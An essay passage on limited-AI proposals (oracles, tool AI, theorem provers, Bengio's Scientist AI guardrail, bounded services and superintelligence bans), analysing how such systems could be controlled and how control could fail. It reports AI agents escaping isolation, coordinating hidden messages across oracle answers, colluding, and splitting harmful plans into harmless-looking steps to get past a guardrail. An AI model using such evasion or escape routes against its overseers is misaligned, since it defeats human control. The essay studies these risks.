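The operators also have to know how long a message can be before it becomes dangerous. Suppose they trust any 5-bit message but need to pick out one of 1,024 answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check the first half on its own, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. If they can check only the complete answer, the two oracles could each supply half of a harmful message.

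A single oracle could also spread a message over many answers if it cared about future rewards. A hundred 10-bit answers add up to 125 characters, enough for a short sentence. The design therefore requires an oracle that cares only about its current answer. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents built a message board, which suggests that it may be hard to keep runs separate.

Even if it works as intended, a low-bandwidth oracle can only choose among answers that someone else has thought of. It can pick the most promising drug from a list, but it can't design a new drug, write a program or draft a treaty. Useful questions were scarce enough that Armstrong later ran a contest on LessWrong offering $1,000 for good ones.

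### Google Maps and the case for tools

Both designs start from an AI that would escape if it could. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this was the wrong starting point. In May 2012 he explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell wouldn't recommend donating to the institute, an AI risk organization that Yudkowsky had helped to found. The institute wanted to work out how to give a powerful AI goals compatible with human interests. Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of an unfavorable outcome above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the institute's plan. He complained that the institute had neglected a safer option, which he called a tool.

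Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. As he describes it, an agent works out which action would maximize some quantity and then carries it out, while a tool makes the same calculation but shows a person the result, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives. A programmer who can separate the calculation from the execution can leave the execution out. Karnofsky thought people wouldn't need to confine such a system, because it wouldn't want anything and would have no reason to trick them.

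He also expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, since almost all existing software could run that way. If a tool needed more data, its output could specify what to collect and why. If programmers used a tool to improve itself, they could set the process to stop after a fixed number of rounds and produce another tool.

Yudkowsky replied that "show the user a plan" is much harder to program than to say in English. A general planning tool would need to understand what the user wants, model the world, find a plan and explain it. Google Maps does an easy version of each task. A general problem has far too many possible plans to check them all, so the tool's answer would depend on how it searched. The explanation might also be worthless. If the tool recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people couldn't tell from reading the sequence whether it would work.

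Requiring plans that people can understand and will accept doesn't solve this, because the tool then has to predict its users' reactions. Yudkowsky used a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. A tool built to give accurate predictions could tell him that he is certain to die soon. He despairs and kills himself, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky argued that the designers of tools would have to solve many of the same problems as the designers of agents, though he didn't claim that any particular failure was certain, and he allowed that tools might turn out to be the best option.

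Language models have since given each of them some support. Karnofsky was right that very capable AI could arrive as a system that answers questions and waits. But he expected programmers to write the calculation and the display as separate steps that anyone could inspect, and nobody writes a neural network's reasoning by hand. Its developers can stop it from carrying out a plan, but they can't easily tell whether its explanation of the plan is complete.

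### Whether tools turn into agents

Even a perfectly safe tool helps only if people keep using it as a tool. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that they won't, mostly because users and developers will want agents. People who ask for directions want to reach their destination, and traders want profits more than excellent advice. Having a person approve each step also limits the pace, however fast the software becomes.

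Human approval may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and later chose among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human errors such as clicking on the wrong square increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because an agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It may need about a thousand doses if somebody else picks them at random, but only about ten if it chooses each one itself, because it can then halve the remaining range every time. Similarly, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, but it became superhuman only after it played against itself.

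Gwern adds that an agent can always choose only to communicate, so it can match any tool and may beat it. This argument assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance, whereas the case for tools is that the extra safety might be worth some loss of performance.

The history of coding assistants fits the economic argument well. Early ones suggested a few lines for the programmer to accept. Current agents edit files, run the program and work for hours between instructions. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered, people stepped in only briefly between long stretches of work by Claude Code. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that companies built such agents on purpose because their users want them.

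Coding also shows why agency can improve results. Suppose a model writes a correct program 40% of the time. If it can test its work and make up to five independent attempts, it succeeds about 92% of the time. A programmer could run the tests and paste in the error messages, but most would soon let the model do this itself.

The argument about intelligence has held up less well. Boaz Barak has replied to Gwern that training on fixed data is hard to beat for turning computing power into intelligence, and that agents can then use the result. Modern language models learn a great deal by predicting existing text before they practice any task. Practice helps most where a computer can quickly check the outcome, as in coding. An agent that advises on coalition governments would wait years for comparable feedback, so it might learn little more from acting than a tool learns from history books. People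 might still turn the tool into an agent to save themselves work.

A tool can also recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool that has to find the best realistic plan for using its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may well be to let it act. The tool could recommend this without wanting power. The owner can refuse, but may find that hard if competitors have already accepted such plans.

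A system kept as a tool can also strengthen other systems. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that planning tools which are largely harmless by themselves will speed up the agents people build later, because those agents can use the tools too. A company that refused to build agents might still supply strategic advice to agents built by others.

One participant in *Superintelligence 16* asked whether anything short of an enforced treaty could stop people from moving from tools to agents. Another replied that people might use tool AI for only about ten years, so the arrangement wouldn't have to stay stable for long. That is a more modest aim than keeping AI in tool form permanently, but even ten years would be difficult because agents are already on sale.

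### A safe oracle still serves whoever asks

Armstrong and O'Rourke define safety as not escaping, but an oracle that never tries to escape can still help a tyrant. Bostrom warned that even an oracle that worked as intended could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, which the operator might not use for the common good. The oracle's political knowledge matters most in this case, because the operator can take the actions that the designers prevented the oracle from taking.

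Very short answers can be enough to make an oracle dangerous. In the earlier example, a coup plot depends on 20 officers, each with a 10% chance of refusing and exposing it. A reliable low-bandwidth oracle could tell the leader which officers would refuse in 20 yes-or-no answers, a total of 20 bits. He could then replace those officers, two on average, before he began.

Technical answers carry the same risk. The novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used language models much like oracles, asking questions and doing all the physical work themselves. The results don't settle how much the models helped them. Software is a simpler case, because if an oracle writes a working cyberattack, the user has little left to do except run it.

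Bostrom considered building an oracle that would refuse to answer if it predicted catastrophic consequences. This conflicts with the counterfactual design, which is safe because the oracle has no goal that depends on what happens after people read its answers. Bostrom's oracle would have to predict the effects of its answers, and somebody would have to give it a standard for which effects are acceptable. One reader of *Superintelligence 15* worried about a dictator controlling an oracle and thought this risk was a reason to give AI some autonomy, such as the ability to refuse a genocidal command.

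Operators could have a separate system screen the questions without changing the oracle. They could also require several people to approve each question, much as a missile launch may need two officers with separate keys. Another reader of *Superintelligence 15* noted that this depends on the approvers being honest. If they all work for the same leader, as the officers in a coup might, requiring several approvals offers little protection.

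## Theorem provers and Scientist AI: recent proposals for AI that stays limited

A tyrant can misuse an oracle even if it works as intended, and its owners have commercial reasons to turn it into an agent. More recent proposals for limited AI face the same two problems. The limited system has to be safe and, unlike a pocket calculator, useful enough that developers would stop there instead of building something more capable.

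### An AI that only proves theorems

One very restricted proposal is an AI that only proves theorems. A person writes a mathematical statement in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a computer check proofs. The AI looks for a proof or a disproof, and a simple, trusted program checks every step, so nobody has to read the proof.

This leaves the AI almost no way to influence people through its answers, even if it has great political skill. Its proof may run to a million lines, but people learn only that the statement is true, that it is false, or that the AI failed. By the measure Armstrong and O'Rorke used for their oracles, a choice among three results conveys about 1.6 bits. The AI can't pass off a false proof, because the checker would reject it.

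The checker could still have a bug, or the person could write a slightly different statement from the one they meant. The AI might also attack the computer it runs on, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did in July. But if the isolation holds, this is about as safe as a powerful AI could be.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI that only proves theorems would be useful enough. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they ask what statement an AI could prove that would stop the next AI from gaining control of a laboratory and ruining the future. Some people reply that governments should ban every AI except theorem provers. Yudkowsky and Soares think this might work, but only because of the worldwide enforcement, which would be just as effective if the theorem provers never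 proved anything.

Others answer that somebody is bound to think of an important statement to prove. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that finding the statement is the hard part. Nobody can prove the English sentence "I am safe to use" until someone defines safety precisely for an enormous mass of computations. They think anyone who could do this would know enough about intelligence to design a safe AI without the proof.

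That last inference is hasty. Mathematicians could state Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years before anyone proved it, so a precise definition of safety might still leave a lot of work for a prover. But nobody has such a definition, and their question is still unanswered.

Precise definitions do exist for some software. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, though seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of code. A good AI prover might make such proofs practical for ordinary software, providing the kind of defence against hacking that Barak and Edelman hoped for. That would be very valuable, but a company could still train a dangerous AI on perfectly secure computers.

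Yudkowsky and Soares set a high standard by asking for a result that protects the world from everyone else's AI. A developer deciding whether to stop at theorem provers would judge them by revenue instead, and proofs almost certainly earn less than agents that write software, answer customers and run errands.

### Red cars, blue cars and AlphaFold

Other proposals give an AI one important job and assume that it will do nothing else. Yudkowsky and Soares say that senior people in the industry once suggested using a very persuasive AI, which would only have to talk, to convince politicians worldwide to ban dangerous AI. Yudkowsky and Soares object on ethical grounds, and they also think the job requires far too much ability to be safe. They write that an AI trained to be very good at driving red cars will also drive blue ones. Similarly, an AI that could win over wary world leaders would have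 to understand people well enough to use the same reasoning for other purposes.

Some systems have stayed narrow in subject. Chess engines have been far better than any human for many years without gaining skills outside chess. AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It helped two of its creators win a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing an email. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it needed a separately trained network for each, and the chess network couldn't play Go.

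The difference seems to be how much of the world a task involves. A chess position contains everything a player needs to find the best move. A minister's decision to support a bill might depend on her donors, her rivals, that morning's news or an old quarrel with the bill's sponsor. An AI needs broad knowledge to anticipate all of that, so the comparison with cars fits politics much better than chess or proteins.

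Yudkowsky and Soares accept that chess engines are narrow and think this is why Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, had much less economic effect than ChatGPT. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can be far more useful than Deep Blue was. After AlphaFold's success, Google DeepMind still went on to build the general-purpose Gemini models.

They also argue that if good arguments are enough to convince politicians, people can make those arguments now, and that if the job takes superhuman persuasion, the AI is dangerous. An AI that patiently answered every legislator's questions might fall between these cases, since it could be useful without being able to talk anyone into anything. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI beat elite debaters largely by supplying more information more quickly, which may not require a detailed model of the listener.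 However, that AI was a general language model, so the experiments give no reason to think that a narrow system could do the job.

### Where the mathematics of 2026 came from

Mathematics should be the demanding intellectual work best suited to a narrow system. A proof doesn't depend on current events, and a computer can check it, so an AI can practice without waiting for people to judge the result. In 2024, AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, helped DeepMind reach the silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, by writing proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI said it was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for the Olympiad.

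General models have since moved on to unsolved problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) announced results that each solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. They came from an early version of GPT-6 Astra, the model that later broke into AISI's Zero Energy network. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark helped mathematicians solve five open problems through a normal chat window.

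The largest collection appeared on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. It also cites Scientific American's report that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI calls the system a frontier model but hasn't disclosed its training, so outsiders can't rule out extensive specialized training in mathematics.

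The claims also need checking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean. People have to read and judge the arguments for the rest, which lets the AI communicate much more to its readers than a proof-only system could.

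Specialized provers are still under development. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) mentions several mathematics start-ups, including Harmonic, Axiom Math and Math Inc. Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad problems with proofs in Lean, but it relies on a language model that reasons in ordinary prose before formalizing its ideas. The most prominent results of 2026 seem to have come from general models, with Lean as the checker.

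Broad reading may be part of the reason. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Mathematicians judged the result less novel than it first appeared, but a prover limited to formal proofs might not have found those ideas.

A company can make a general model behave like a theorem prover by accepting only Lean files from it. This would limit what the model can do without narrowing the range of subjects it covers. The model could be perfectly safe when used this way, but the company would still own a system with the skills to hack and persuade, and the company could lift the restriction whenever it liked.

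### Scientist AI

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an AI with broad understanding will have goals it could serve better by escaping. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to train an AI that has the understanding but no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this design Scientist AI. Earlier oracle designs relied instead on confining a powerful AI that might try to escape.

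The system has two parts. The first, the world model, proposes theories that could explain the available data. It weights each theory by how well it predicts the data and how simple it is. The weight halves for every extra bit needed to describe the theory, so if two theories fit the data equally well, one that takes ten more bits gets about a thousandth of the other's weight.

The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true. It does this by averaging over the theories according to their weights. If two plausible theories disagree, the estimate takes both into account. Its probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the statements it rates at 70% turn out to be true.

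Scientist AI also has to avoid simply repeating what people say. Its training data might contain a politician's claim that a new law has cut crime. The system treats it as an observation that the politician said this, and tries to work out whether the claim is true. The politician may have said it because the law worked, or to win votes. An ordinary language model learns to produce the kind of thing a politician would say, and may pick up human goals in the process.

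Bengio and his co-authors think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the means to act, and goals. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence but can act only by giving probabilities, and they try to prevent goals from arising. Its training data are fixed, and it never gets a reward for what happens after people read its answers. It also starts afresh with every question, so it has no memory in which to keep a long-term plan.

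Scientist AI would therefore understand politics without engaging in it. It could estimate how likely a bribe was to change a senator's vote, but it would have no preference about whether the vote changed.

### Blocking another system's action

Developers might build agents anyway, so Bengio and his colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the chance that the action will cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is above a set limit.

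Suppose an agent wants to install an update on a hospital's computers, and the limit is 1%. The guardrail considers three theories about the update.

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm if true | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update is routine | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| It conflicts with older equipment | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| It contains hidden malicious code | 5% | 60% | 3% |

The total is about 3.6%, so the guardrail blocks the update. A system that used only the most likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1% and allowed it.

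If the limit were 5%, the averaging rule would allow the update. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious rule. The paper compares the theories to a committee in which one member is right but nobody knows who. If all the members are equally credible, the safe course is to listen to whoever predicts the most harm. If some are more credible than others, the guardrail picks the theory that contributes most to the total and uses that theory's estimate. Here it would pick the malicious-code theory, use its estimate of 60%, and block the update.

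Bengio and his co-authors prove that this cautious estimate will be at least as high as the true risk, given enough independent observations from an unchanging source. The proof requires the true theory to be among those the system considers, so the guarantee doesn't apply if nobody has thought of the way the update could go wrong.

Caution can also do harm, because the hospital has lost a security fix if the update was routine. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, has a newer version of the rule that helps when doing nothing is also risky. It measures how much more harm would follow from giving an answer than from withholding it.

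A limit on each action doesn't limit the total risk. An agent that took 100 actions, each with an independent 0.9% chance of causing harm, would stay under a 1% limit every time and still have about a 60% chance of causing harm at least once. The agent might also divide a harmful plan into steps that look harmless. The guardrail would have to judge where a series of actions was leading, and it would need strategic understanding to do this against a clever agent.

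### LawZero's results so far

LawZero's main result is a mathematical argument, which appears in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with its guardrail in place, its chance of causing a particular serious harm would be above a set limit. The central result is

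chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favors some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million.

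Those numbers are only illustrative. Bengio and his co-authors argue that R is small because a major disaster would require the predictor to underestimate harm consistently across many questions, and few predictors would do so by chance. They argue that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. The 2026 paper also lists requirements for separating facts from people's claims, an important part of the system, but gives no finished method for doing it.

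Errors could be consistent without being deliberate. If the predictor wrongly treated a certain chemical as harmless, it would underestimate the danger in every question about that chemical. The 2026 paper leaves open whether the data would be good enough for the system to recognize every hazard. It also doesn't cover questions designed to fool the system, which is a serious gap for a guardrail. Agents like those that attacked Hugging Face to learn about their scorer might study a guardrail just as closely.

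### Whether goals could arise anyway

Even a system that only predicts could influence events through its predictions. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run on the bank, while a forecast that it will survive can keep customers calm, so either might come true. A system free to choose between them has some power over the outcome. Bengio and his co-authors proposed in 2025 that users could ask the system what would happen if its answer had no influence, an approach similar to Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle. In the 2026 version, separate software that people can inspect chooses between self-fulfilling predictions.

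A hidden goal might also arise inside the neural network. Bengio and colleagues reply that a theory containing a hidden agenda would take more bits to describe, so it would get much less weight. But any good theory of the world already has to describe people who lie and scheme, so the extra bits would only have to connect that description to the system's own answers. Nobody knows how many bits that would take.

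The 2026 paper adds that the system should write its reasoning as plain statements and estimate the probability of each one, so that a scheme would either show up in the explanation or make the predictions less accurate. Bengio and colleagues admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem, since a network could hold beliefs it never states. They think acting on such beliefs would still require the coordinated errors that they argue are unlikely. Without a reward for influencing people, an AI has one less major reason to develop goals, but only tests on large trained systems can show whether that is enough.

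People could also use a system without goals to pursue their own. Bengio and his co-authors warn that a user could ask Scientist AI to design a biological weapon, write propaganda or plan how to suppress an opposition party. They would use a second copy of the system to screen the questions and answers, but say laws and treaties would also be necessary.

### The cost of a guardrail

Bengio thinks a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he wanted LawZero to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. LawZero has since secured government backing. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the C$300 million will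 help pay for more researchers and computing power. That is a large sum for a nonprofit but small compared with what the leading companies spend.

The guardrail would also make the agent more expensive to run. If it evaluated ten explanations for every action, and each took as much computing as the action itself, the agent would cost eleven times as much to run. Checking only the riskiest 5% of actions would add just 50% to the original cost, but the system would need a way to identify those actions first.

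LawZero says that accuracy and safety support each other in its design, so developers wouldn't have to trade one for the other. This is plausible for predictions, but customers also want AI to do tasks that prediction alone can't, such as booking flights or repairing software. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that anyone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, doing it, and reporting the result. LawZero itself is now working on agentic extensions.

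Developers seem unlikely to build only Scientist AI, but they could use it as a guardrail for their agents. Those agents would cost more and sometimes refuse to act. A company whose agents had just broken into another company's systems might accept these drawbacks, unless its competitors were selling faster agents without a guardrail.

### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that very advanced AI doesn't have to be a single general agent. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that together could do everything a general agent could, with each system doing a particular job with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services when people needed them.

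A service can have broad knowledge and still be bounded. Drexler pointed out that a good translation system needs to know a lot about the world, but its job ends when it delivers the translation. He expected bounded services to speed up AI research too, with many separate tools improving one another under human direction. Developers could then make rapid progress without a self-improving agent.

These services would be more useful than a theorem prover because they would do the work that customers pay for. Companies have partly adopted this idea by selling AI for coding, customer service and research, where much of the work consists of limited tasks. But they mostly run these services on a few general models, so the limits come from the instructions and permissions that each copy receives.

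Such limits can fail. In July, OpenAI's agents each had a limited job and were supposed to work separately, but hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Services built by different developers and trained differently might be less likely to cooperate, though Bengio and his co-authors warn that even narrow systems could collude.

The services could also be dangerous in combination under human control. A leader with separate services for hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design would have most of the superpowers on Bostrom's list, even if no single system had more than one. Drexler recognized that people could misuse AI services or use them to build dangerous agents. He argues that people don't need such agents to get the benefits of AI, but someone could still build one for convenience.

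### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the greatest danger comes from AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at the same time. He argues that systems with only one or two of these properties can be powerful tools, although some would still need strict regulation. He wants governments to prevent the combination of all three by limiting the computing power used to train and run AI, and by imposing heavier legal liability on developers whose systems combine them.

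The table applies his test roughly to several kinds of system.

| System | Autonomous | General | Highly intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | Yes, at predicting protein shapes |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes, at driving |
| Scientist AI, if it works | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent built on a general model | Yes | Yes | Yes at coding, less so at judgment |

A superhuman coder with no knowledge beyond code would lack generality, so it would count as a tool under Aguirre's test. Today's coding agents are closer to the dangerous combination because their underlying models also contain knowledge of law, history and politics.

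Some of these properties are also easier to restore than others. Developers might only have to write a program that carries out an oracle's suggestions and reports back the results to make it autonomous, whereas making AlphaFold general would amount to training a new system. Limits on subject are therefore harder to undo than limits on action, but they also give up more of what customers want.

### What a ban on superintelligence would still allow

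If limited AI isn't attractive enough for developers to stop there voluntarily, governments could make them stop. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bengio signed it. In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the United States.

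The statement describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A ban using this definition would allow chess engines, AlphaFold and theorem provers. It would also allow today's general models and agents, and even a superhuman coder, as long as people were still better at enough other tasks. Someone who thinks AI needs strategic and political skill before it could take over might accept that. But the ban would do little about misuse, because an AI can help with a cyberattack or a weapon long before it surpasses people at essentially everything.

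The ban would also be hard to time. In AI 2027, a superintelligent AI researcher becomes superintelligent in every field within about a month. A regulator who waited until a system met the definition would be too late, so the ban would have to restrict some of the research leading to such systems. This might mean limiting computing power, as Aguirre suggests, or automated AI research, and either limit could also delay useful systems.

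The definition depends on what a system can do, whether or not it has goals, so it could also cover a sufficiently capable Scientist AI. Bengio's position is still consistent, because the statement would allow the ban to end once scientists agreed that superintelligence could be safe, and he hopes to give them a reason to agree.

A ban would also reduce how useful limited AI has to be. At present, a developer compares a theorem prover or a guarded agent with the more powerful system it could build instead, or that a rival might build first. If governments enforced a ban everywhere, limited AI would only have to be useful enough for voters to keep supporting the ban. New medicines designed with narrow AI would help maintain that support, but it could collapse if people believed another country was secretly building superintelligence.
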